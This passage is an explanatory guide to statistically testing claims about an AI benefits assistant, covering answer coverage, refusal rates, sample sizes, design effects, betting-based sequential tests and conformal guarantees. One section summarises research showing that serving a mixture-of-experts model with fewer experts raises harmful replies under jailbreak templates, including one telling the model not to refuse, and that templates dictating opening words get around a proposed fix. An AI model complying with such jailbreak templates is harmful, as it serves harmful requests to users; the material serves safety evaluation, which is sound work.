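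The trial's 96% coverage and the Thai figures of below 80% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that coverage fell when this technology left the trial. They come from different systems, and the trial's figure is based on patients after every permitted retry, while the Thai figures are based on images. Only 64.7% of the trial's patients completed the set of four photographs at the first attempt, so its coverage without retries was closer to 65%. Some patients needed as many as five retries, and 23.6% needed drops to widen their pupils before the system could give a result.

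The Thai rejections still mattered, because a busy clinic may have no time for five retries. To predict coverage there, a tester would need to know how many attempts the nurses could make and whether they could use the drops. Similarly, a benefits assistant that answers after three rephrasings has high coverage only for residents who persist.

Image quality varies between clinics in the United States too. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that in Temple University research, photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two ophthalmology clinics.

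Google's system later did well in Thailand on the cases it graded. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system was 94.7% accurate and found 91.4% of cases, while the specialists who checked the images found 84.8%. The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. It also reported a single referral rate of 31.5% that combined ungradable images, disease and poor eyesight, so readers cannot calculate coverage from it. Google says the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings.

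### The same questions in a different configuration

A change in serving configuration can change which answers a threshold withholds, even when the inputs stay the same. Lowering a model's temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probability of each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the model gives two options 75% and 25% at the higher temperature, it gives them 90% and 10% at the lower one. An assistant with a threshold of 85% would withhold the answer at the higher temperature and show it at the lower one, although it has no more information than before.

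Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how numerical precision and temperature affect the *set coverage* of conformal sets, which is the share of inputs for which the list of options contains the correct one. They tested eight small language models on four benchmarks, in 12 configurations that combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. They set the threshold using labelled examples run in one configuration, with a target of 90% set coverage, and then had the models answer in the same configuration or another.

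With the models answering at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, the results were as follows, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | Matched settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, the average effects were within a few points of the target. MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions are difficult, and the correct option often has a modest probability, so sharpening the probabilities can easily push it below the threshold. For example, if three options have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, halving the temperature changes them to 82%, 9% and 9%, and a rule that keeps every option above 15% then drops two of them.

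Low temperatures caused the most problems, but the size of the effect varied too much between models and benchmarks to predict. The averages also don't isolate the effect of numerical precision, because even when Doula and Mühlhäuser held the answering temperature at 0.5 and averaged over precisions, the labelled examples came from configurations with other temperatures.

The temperature range of 0.5 to 2 is wider than many operators would use. A supplier who knows the live configuration can avoid the problem by setting the threshold for that configuration. If the configuration may vary, the supplier can use the most cautious of the thresholds, which restored set coverage in nearly all cases but made the lists longer. For claim A, the supplier should therefore report both the configuration in which it set the threshold and the one in which it measured the result.

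### Refusals from a model with fewer experts

Changing how a model is served can also weaken its refusals, even when ordinary accuracy tests show no problem. Many open-weight models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each word fragment passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. An operator can speed up such a model by using fewer experts per fragment, often by changing a single setting.

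Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested how using fewer experts affects refusals in *SafeStart*. They gave nine models 472 harmful requests, first with the usual number of experts and then with about two thirds of them. They also repeated the requests inside jailbreak templates, one of which tells the model not to apologise or refuse. A model grader labelled each reply as safe or harmful. With that template, the share of harmful replies from each of the seven models in the main analysis was as follows.

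| Model | All experts | About two thirds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 41.7% | 42.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6% | 6.0% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | 5.8% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9% | 81.6% | −5.3 |

The first three increases were statistically significant, and the last two models became safer. The other two of the nine models got worse only when they lost more experts. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have seen little wrong. Without the template, Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful replies to 7.6% of requests in both configurations, so a test of claim B that used only plain requests would have missed the largest change in the table.

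The comparison is convincing because every model received the same requests in both configurations. For Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 replies changed from safe to harmful and 14 changed from harmful to safe. If the number of experts made no difference, the two kinds of change should be about equally common. Rerunning the original models with the requests in a different order changed the share of harmful replies by at most 2.75 percentage points.

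Human labels that counted only clearly harmful replies still supported the result for Qwen1.5-MoE, but reduced the effect to 13.6 points. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the human estimate was 2.5 points, which could be chance. The grader counted many partial answers as harmful, and removing experts produced more partial answers.

Of the 101 replies that became harmful, 92 already differed from the original in their first fragment. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore kept all the experts for the prompt and the first eight fragments, and used fewer only after that. This brought the change to between −0.6 and +1.3 points for the three affected models, and kept at least 85% of the speed gain when the model handled 8 or 32 requests at once.

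In a further test on 889 new requests, using fewer experts throughout raised the harmful share by 5.8 to 21.4 points, while protecting the start limited the rise to 0.6 to 2.6 points. Templates that dictate the opening words can get around the protection. Under one such template, Ling-lite's harmful share rose by 12.5 points with the protection and 6.8 points without it.

All nine models are small by current standards, and several comply with harmful requests far too often to satisfy claim B in any configuration. The results don't show how much a frontier model would change, but the direction of change can differ from one model to the next, so a supplier can't rely on a test of somebody else's model.

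### Paired tests for languages, conversations and agents

The same design works for other shifts in refusal. To test a new language, the tester gives the assistant each prohibited request in English and in translation, after a fluent caseworker has confirmed that the translation still breaks the policy. Suppose the assistant refuses 495 of 500 requests in English, or 99%. In Somali, it complies with 20 of the requests it refused in English and refuses 2 that it had allowed, so it refuses 477, or 95.4%. If language made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tests.

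For long conversations, the tester can make each request once on its own and once after twenty turns of ordinary questions about benefits. For an agent, the tester can pair a request in chat with a matching task that uses tools.

A test needs to include requests that the assistant didn't refuse the first time. Gupta and colleagues compared chat with tool use, but they started only from requests that the models had refused in chat, so they could only observe changes away from refusal. Some replies change between identical runs, and some requests that a model allows in chat might fail or be refused when tools are available. Their figures therefore don't measure the net change in the refusal rate. To estimate that, the tester needs to run all the requests in both forms and repeat the original form to see how many replies change without any shift.

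## How many tests a claim needs

If the benefits assistant refuses all 100 prohibited requests in a test, that doesn't show that it refuses 99% of such requests. An assistant that misses 2% of them would still refuse all 100 about 13% of the time. The number of requests needed depends on the limit, the confidence level, and how far the assistant's true rate is from the limit.

### What a clean result shows

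A *clean result* is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is 5% or less, a clean result rules out p at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If a system fails on a fraction p of prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 0.05 at n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is 298.1 for p = 1%, so 299 independent prompts without a failure bound the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For any n prompts without a failure, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which is the rule of three that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983.

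The rule of three became popular in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised doctors to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and gave it for samples of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluator, reports no false alarms in 20 trials and an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, compared with the 15% that the rule of three would give.

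Treating an upper bound as an estimate of the rate can lead to poor decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from a Bayesian position that 95% bounds chosen for caution may backfire in later calculations, so it is better to state existing knowledge as a prior probability. Suppose one assistant misses none of 299 prohibited requests and another misses 15 of 3,000. Their upper bounds are 1.0% and 0.8%, so a city that chose the assistant with the lower bound would choose the second, mainly because it had been tested more.

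### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance of occurring:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. The table gives the fewest tests that bring the upper bound down to each of claim B's limits.

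| Failures observed | Tests needed for a 1% limit | Tests needed for a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 149 |
| 1 | 473 | 236 |
| 2 | 628 | 313 |
| 3 | 773 | 386 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Moving down the table after each failure gives the assistant extra chances to pass.

To refute a claim, the tester needs the lower bound instead, which is the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this bound is zero when no failures appear, and that raising it above zero can take a very large sample if failures are rare. In a test of 299 prohibited requests, seven or more misses would refute the 1% limit, while one to six would neither confirm nor refute it.

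### Claim B needs two samples

Claim B limits missed refusals to 1% of prohibited requests and over-refusals to 2% of permitted ones. The two rates are measured on different requests, so each needs its own sample and test. No errors on 299 prohibited and 149 permitted requests would confirm both limits, but an assistant that satisfies the claim could easily make at least one. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 prohibited requests without a miss only 22% of the time. Even at a rate of 0.1%, it would do so only 74% of the time.

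A test's *power* is the chance that it confirms a true claim, and testers often aim for 80%. If an assistant misses 0.5% of prohibited requests, the test needs about 1,940 prohibited requests, with up to 12 misses allowed. If the assistant over-refuses 1% of permitted requests, the test needs about 970 permitted requests, also with up to 12 failures allowed. Each test then has about 82% power. If the results are independent, the assistant passes both tests only 67% of the time, so a tester who wants 80% power for the whole claim needs larger samples.

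The number of requests needed rises steeply as the true miss rate approaches the limit. At a true miss rate of 0.8%, a test needs about 14,000 prohibited requests to reach 80% power. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies for simulated robots, describes the same pattern. Certifying a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes only about 45 runs if none fail, but the requirement grows quickly once failures appear. A supplier whose assistant barely satisfies claim B may therefore find it cheaper to improve the assistant, or promise less, than to pay for the test.

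### Claim A depends on the answers given

Only answered questions provide evidence about selective risk. Suppose the assistant is truly wrong in 3% of its answers and the tester wants 80% power to show that the rate is below 5%. The usual approximation is

n = (z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the limit (0.05), p₁ is the assumed true rate (0.03), z₁ is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The result is about 630 answers, and the assistant passes if at most 22 of them are wrong. At 70% coverage, the tester has to ask about 900 questions to get 630 answers. If the assistant answers fewer than expected, the tester can keep asking until there are 630, as long as the decision to continue doesn't depend on how many were wrong.

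The squared difference in the formula's denominator has the most influence on the number of tests needed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a two-sided version of the formula to plan a test of how often safety graders change their verdicts. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 185 items, and a rise from 5% to 8% takes 477. For claim A, a true error rate of 4% instead of 3% would raise the requirement from 630 answers to about 2,740.

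All 900 questions count towards the coverage floor. The assistant has to answer about 653 of them, or 72.6%, to show at 95% confidence that its coverage exceeds 70%. If its true coverage is 75%, it will reach that number about 95% of the time. If its true coverage is exactly 70%, it satisfies the claim, but the test will nearly always fail to show this. If its true coverage is 72%, the test would need about 3,200 questions for 80% power. The supplier should therefore set the promised floor a few points below the coverage it expects.

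### False certification

A test large enough for a 1% limit on the failure rate can be far too small for a stricter limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the probability of *false certification*, in which a model with an unacceptable failure rate shows no failures in a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a model will show no failures 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful prompts, and 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520. Getting the probability below 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

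At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. A test the size of StrongREJECT with no failures would be adequate for claim B's first limit if the prompts came from the population the claim names, but it would be weak evidence for a promise of 99.9%. If residents made 10,000 prohibited requests a year, a 99% promise would allow up to 90 more false declarations or similar failures than a 99.9% promise.

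The false-certification probability is calculated for an assumed failure rate, so it differs from the probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe. To calculate the second probability, the city has to say how likely it thought each failure rate was before testing. Kaur compares pairs of rates, one twice the other. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 458 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 10. The multiple the city should require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If it starts from even odds and considers wrongly approving an assistant 100 times as bad as delaying one unnecessarily, it needs a multiple of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts.

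Under the same comparison, a result with one failure can still support the lower rate. A clean result on 520 prompts favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 14. A single failure in 520 still favours 0.5% by a factor of nearly 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

These calculations treat prompts as interchangeable and don't account for how well a probing procedure separates safe models from unsafe ones. When the prompts are attacks, that can matter more than the number of prompts.

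### Similar prompts and repeated draws

The sample sizes so far assume independent tests. If a caseworker writes 30 prohibited requests and paraphrases each one ten ways, the resulting 300 prompts provide much less information than 300 unrelated requests would, because an assistant that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others.

The *design effect*, which comes from Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, estimates the loss:

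design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variance that lies between groups. The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect. Kaur notes that even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 widens it by 22.5%.

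If ρ is 0.5 for the caseworker's paraphrases, the design effect is 5.5 and the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. With no failures, the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 5.5% on the failure rate. Kaur warns against this shortcut because the design effect describes variance, while the Clopper-Pearson formula needs a count of independent tests. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups, gives an upper bound of about 3.4% with the same correlation. Both bounds are well above 1%, so the test doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1%.

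*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems made by varying the details in templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation across samples of 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation between variants of the same template was 0.74. An ordinary 95% interval on the ten-template samples contained the true score only about half the time, because the interval was hardly any wider even though the scores varied much more.

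The design-effect formula predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but the actual multiplier on held-out questions was 3.52. Most of the gap disappeared when Qiu accounted for the limited number of templates available, which had made scores from the 100-problem comparison samples unusually stable. A tester using a small bank of prompts would need the same adjustment.

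Other groupings matter less. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, the correlation within a software repository was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.001 within subjects on MMLU-Pro when comparing pairs of models. But with about 859 questions per subject, even that small correlation gives a design effect of 1.9.

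As the number of replies to one prompt grows, their combined value approaches 1/ρ independent tests but never exceeds it, where ρ is the correlation between those replies. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand replies to one prompt are worth less than one reply to each of two separate prompts. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times each, and the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

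Reports sometimes leave out what a tester would need to adjust for this. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. The card lists failures on four of 328 prompts, with five replies drawn for each prompt. A tester can use these counts to calculate a failure rate per prompt, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The failure rate per reply also matters because users receive replies, but the tester can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of failed replies.

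### A fall in refusals that disappeared

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own output and used a set of harmful requests to check whether it still refused. The refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points with ten prompts, which would have agreed with earlier reports that self-training erodes safety, but the fall disappeared with 50 prompts. Small samples and repeated draws together produced the false alarm. In a ten-prompt test, one prompt changing from refusal to compliance lowers the rate by 10 points.

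The 50-prompt test was still too small. Xu and colleagues drew four replies to each prompt, for 200 in total, and found a design effect between 1.8 and 2.8, so the replies gave about as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones. They ran the test three times on the same saved versions of a second self-trained model. The measured changes in refusal were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the middle one was statistically significant. Someone who ran the test only once could have gotten that result and published it as a safety finding.

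The test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so Xu and colleagues conclude that training changed refusals by less than that, if at all. They recommend adding more prompts rather than more draws per prompt.

### Separate limits for each language or topic

An overall refusal rate is weak evidence about small groups. If 2% of prohibited requests are in Somali, a random sample of 299 will contain about six. Even if the assistant refuses all six, the upper bound on its miss rate in Somali is 39%. A supplier that promises 99% refusal in every language needs 299 requests in each, all refused, so ten languages take 2,990 requests.

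The tester may also need a stricter confidence level, depending on the conclusion to be drawn. If the city will approve the assistant only when all ten languages pass, each test can stay at 95% confidence. An assistant in breach in Somali, for example, has to pass the Somali test to be approved, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. For the same reason, the tests of claim B's two halves need no stricter level either.

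If the city will instead approve each language that passes, each test adds another chance of a wrongful pass. If the assistant were exactly at the limit in all ten languages, the chance of at least one wrongful pass would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each language is allowed a 0.5% chance of a wrongful pass instead of 5%. Passing with a clean result then requires 528 requests per language, or 5,280 in total.

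The same correction applies to a search for failing groups. When Xu and colleagues compared an untrained model with itself on 660 individual maths tests, they found 13 apparent improvements without a correction. They found none with a false-discovery-rate correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni when there are many real effects. A tester who checks 50 combinations of language and topic should expect a few to look bad by chance, and should retest those on new requests.

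### Testing by betting

Testers often want to look at results as they arrive and stop when the answer is clear, but an ordinary confidence interval isn't valid if they do. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that its guarantee applies when the number of questions is fixed in advance and may fail if the results determine when to stop. Suppose a tester plans 299 prohibited requests, extends the test to 473 after one miss, and extends it again to 628 after a second. An assistant with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass 9.3% of the time instead of 5%.

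Testing by betting avoids the problem. The tester imagines starting with a wealth of 1 and betting, before each answer is graded, that the assistant's error rate is below the limit. Kotte uses this form for the error rate among answered inputs:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + κ × (a − r))

Here a is the limit, r is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and κ is the size of the bet. For claim A, a is 0.05. With κ at about 0.42, each right answer multiplies the tester's wealth by 1.021, each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.6, and abstentions leave it unchanged. When wealth reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that selective risk is below 5%.

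The guarantee holds because the game is fair or unfavourable whenever the claim is false. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.021 + 0.05 × 0.6, which is 1, and at higher error rates it is below 1. No stopping rule can make such a game profitable on average. If the tester stops on reaching 20, the average final wealth is therefore at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is *Ville's inequality*, and it holds however often the tester checks the results. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

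The zero-failure bound is the special case in which the tester bets everything each time. For claim B's 1% limit, each refusal multiplies the tester's wealth by 1/0.99, so it reaches 20 after 299 refusals. One miss reduces it to zero, so most testers would bet less.

The average length of a betting test is roughly ln 20, or 3.0, divided by the average growth in log wealth per answer. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves a lower bound of this form for sequential tests in its setting, using the best achievable growth rate. The averages for the bet above are as follows:

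| True error rate | Average answers needed | Fixed-size plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 195 | 630 |
| 2% | 295 | 630 |
| 3% | 615 | 630 |

Betting saves the most answers when the assistant is much better than its claim. At 3%, the rate the fixed plan assumed, betting saves almost none on average, and about one test in seven runs past 1,000 answers. About two thirds of the betting tests would have finished by the 630th answer, when the fixed test has 80% power. At 4%, this bet loses slightly on average, so the test could take thousands of answers or never finish. A smaller bet would need about 2,660 answers. The tester can also adjust κ during the test, provided each bet is set before the next result is known.

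The tester can also use a second wealth process to bet that the error rate is above the limit, which quickly exposes a bad assistant. For claim B, suppose the assistant misses 5% of prohibited requests, and the bet doubles the tester's wealth at each miss and loses about 1% of it at each refusal. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 120 requests on average.

Experiments also show that distinguishing similar models can take many more tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used betting to detect a service that secretly sent some requests to a different model. The method needed about 28 queries on average for one substitute and 68 for another, but reached no decision within 200 queries when the models were hard to tell apart. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that comparing two close models may take almost the full benchmark.

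Betting also lets the tester choose the next case based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues used this to look for groups of inputs that a system handles badly, and sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But a sample that concentrates on suspected weaknesses doesn't estimate the average rate, so it can't confirm either claim as written. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) runs several betting tests in parallel and combines them. For instance, a tester could split the starting wealth equally among ten languages and look for a breach in any of them. If only one language is in breach, its share has to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 1.8 times as long.

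A tester can know how often a system fails without knowing how many kinds of failure they have yet to see. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use betting to put an upper bound on the chance that the next session reveals a new kind. In tests on recorded coding-agent sessions, it took 3,045 sessions on average to get that bound below 10%. Using a model grader and checking some of its labels by hand reduced the number of human labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

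### Weighting towards the deployment mix

All these calculations describe the population that the test sample came from. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and warns that the two may differ. If the live mix differs from both, the tester can sometimes correct for it by weighting each result:

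weight = share of the group in deployment / share of the group in the test

Suppose 80% of the tester's 630 answers are to easy questions and 20% to hard ones, but after the change in the law described earlier, the live answers are 40% easy and 60% hard. Each easy answer in the test gets a weight of 0.5 and each hard one a weight of 3. The weighted error rate then estimates selective risk under the new mix, if the error rates within each group haven't changed.

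Weighting reduces precision because a few results count heavily. Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

There are 504 easy answers and 126 hard ones, so the weights sum to 630 and their squares to 1,260. The effective sample size is 630² / 1,260, or 315, half the number of answers. A tester who needed an effective sample size of 630 would have to collect about 1,260 answers with the old mix, or sample from the new mix.

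Even 315 is too high, because the formula assumes that every answer is equally variable. The heavily weighted hard answers vary more, since they are wrong 12% of the time and the easy ones only 2%. The 95% margin on the weighted error rate is about ±3.4 points, compared with ±3.0 for 315 random answers from the new mix.

The loss in effective sample size depends on how uneven the weights are. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweighted test items to compare language models in 120 settings. The median effective sample size was 90% of the number of items, but the lowest was 14%.

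Weights also work in a betting test. Li and colleagues multiply each recorded failure by its weight and reduce the maximum bet to one divided by the largest possible weight, so that wealth can't become negative. With a largest weight of 3, the maximum bet is a third, which slows the test. Their guarantee requires knowing the ratio between the two mixes, which a city can only estimate from its traffic.

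Weighting the results can't make up for a group that is missing from the test. If the supplier asked nothing about the new disability payment, the test gives no information about it. Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another without some assumption linking the two. In practice, the distributions can differ a lot. By one measure of text similarity, prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled ordinary users' queries. They may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur couldn't check this because there was no public collection of real attacks. To cover the disability payment, the tester has to collect questions about it and grade the answers.

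## What conformal guarantees promise and when they lapse

A tester usually measures the error rate of a finished system. A supplier can instead set an error limit first, then use labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets it. Conformal methods do this without assuming anything about how the model works. The supplier can then offer a *certificate*, a statement that a rate lies within a limit, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. The certified rate is often not the one in claim A, and the assumptions usually fail under distribution shift.

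### Split conformal prediction step by step

Suppose the benefits assistant assigns a probability to each of eight payments for each question, and exactly one payment is right for the resident. Split conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a shortlist of payments.

1. Choose a score for how badly an option fits the question. Here it is 1 minus the option's probability.
2. Collect a *calibration set*, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training the model, and compute the score of the correct option in each. Say there are n = 199 examples.
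3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For α = 5%, that is the 190th of the 199.
4. For a new question, list every option that scores no higher than this. If the 190th score is 0.88, the shortlist contains every payment with a probability of at least 12%.

The shortlist then contains the right payment with probability at least 95%, which is its set coverage. This guarantee depends only on *exchangeability*, the assumption that reordering the calibration examples and the new one would not change their joint probability. Under that assumption, the score of the new question's correct option is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the first 190 with probability 190/200. The calculation uses n + 1 instead of n because the combined ranking includes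 the new example. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, the required position would be beyond the end of the list, and the method would have to include every option.

A poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but with longer shortlists. The assistant could abstain whenever the shortlist has more than one entry, but 95% coverage across all shortlists doesn't mean that 95% of the answers it gives will be right. The guarantee permits 50 misses over 1,000 questions, and if only 200 of those questions have a single-entry shortlist, all 50 misses could fall among them. The conformal rule in SHIFT-JEV often exceeded its error target partly for this reason.

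### Controlling errors instead of misses

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from misses to other losses. A loss here is a number for each example that measures how badly the system did, with a maximum of B. It must never increase as the threshold gets stricter. The supplier picks the least strict threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

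The second term assigns the unseen example the worst possible loss. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on that example is then at most α. If the loss is 1 when the shortlist misses the right option and 0 otherwise, the formula gives exactly the threshold from step 3.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) sets the loss to 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and to 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases this loss. To score confidence, the researchers drew several replies to each question from Google's Gemini Pro, asked the same model which replies agreed, and counted the matches. On questions with short answers, this score did about as well as scores based on the model's probabilities. On a dataset with longer answers, it led to fewer abstentions for the same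 limit on the loss. The score can't detect an error that the model makes in every reply.

With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% limit, the formula becomes (wrong answers + 1) / 1,001 ≤ 5%, which allows at most 49 wrong answers. The supplier would choose 0.85 from the four thresholds in the earlier table for the benefits assistant, because it gives 35 wrong answers and the next lower threshold gives 95.

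### Three promises that all mention 5%

Conformal abstention limits the joint probability that the system answers and is wrong, while claim A limits selective risk, the error rate among answered questions. The table compares the two limits for an assistant that answers 200 of 1,000 questions.

| Promise | Rate limited to 5% | Failures permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Set coverage | Questions whose shortlist omits the right option, out of all questions | 50 shortlists |
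| Joint limit | Questions answered wrongly, out of all questions | 50 wrong answers, or 25% of the 200 |
| Selective risk | Wrong answers, out of answers given | 10 wrong answers |

The last two are related by

joint error rate = coverage × selective risk

so a 5% joint limit at 20% coverage permits a selective risk of 25%. A coverage floor closes the gap. If the assistant answers at least 70% of questions and its joint error rate is at most 3.5%, its selective risk is at most 5%, and claim A holds.

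A certificate's wording may not reveal which rate it limits, so a tester should ask for the formula. For example, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues introduce their "hallucination risk" as the expected proportion of hallucinations in the responses, which sounds like selective risk, but their formula defines the joint rate.

### Why selective risk needs a different method

Selective risk violates the condition that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. For example, if a stricter threshold cut the assistant's answers from 400 to 100 and its wrong answers from 8 to 6, selective risk would rise from 2% to 6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when this condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the supplier chose.

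*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two ways to handle losses that are not monotone in the threshold. The first replaces each example's loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter threshold, which keeps the guarantee for a finite calibration set. The second applies the same replacement to the average loss, and its guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the calibration set grows.

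The first repair fails completely for selective risk. A 5% limit can be written as an average by giving each wrong answer a loss of 0.95, each right answer −0.05 and each abstention 0, and requiring the average loss to be at most 0. The repair raises every right answer's loss to 0, because some stricter threshold would withhold that answer. Nothing then offsets the wrong answers, so no threshold can pass. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The condition on the loss makes the choice of threshold stable when one example is added or removed, and that stability alone is enough for the guarantee. A stable rule for choosing the threshold might therefore work for other losses too.

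*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the problem by having the supplier use the calibration set to test, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that selective risk is above the limit. The supplier keeps only the thresholds for which the test rejects that hypothesis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that this result, like those of the other conformal methods, holds regardless of how good the underlying model is.

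Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes, so the method has to correct for this. Kotte starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and each test limits the chance of that to the chosen level.

On the benefits assistant's 1,000 questions, this procedure gives a less favorable result than conformal abstention did. At a threshold of 0.95, 8 of 400 answers are wrong, and the 95% upper bound on selective risk is about 3.6%, so the threshold meets the 5% limit. At 0.85, 35 of 700 are wrong and the upper bound is about 6.6%, so it fails. The supplier can certify 5% selective risk only at 40% coverage. Certifying it with 700 answers would require that no more than 25 be wrong.

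### An average over calibration sets

The guarantee for conformal risk control holds on average over possible calibration sets and new questions, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The supplier has only one calibration set, which may be an unlucky one. In the shortlist example with 199 calibration questions, about 46% of calibration sets would give true set coverage below 95%, and one in 20 would give coverage below about 92.2%.

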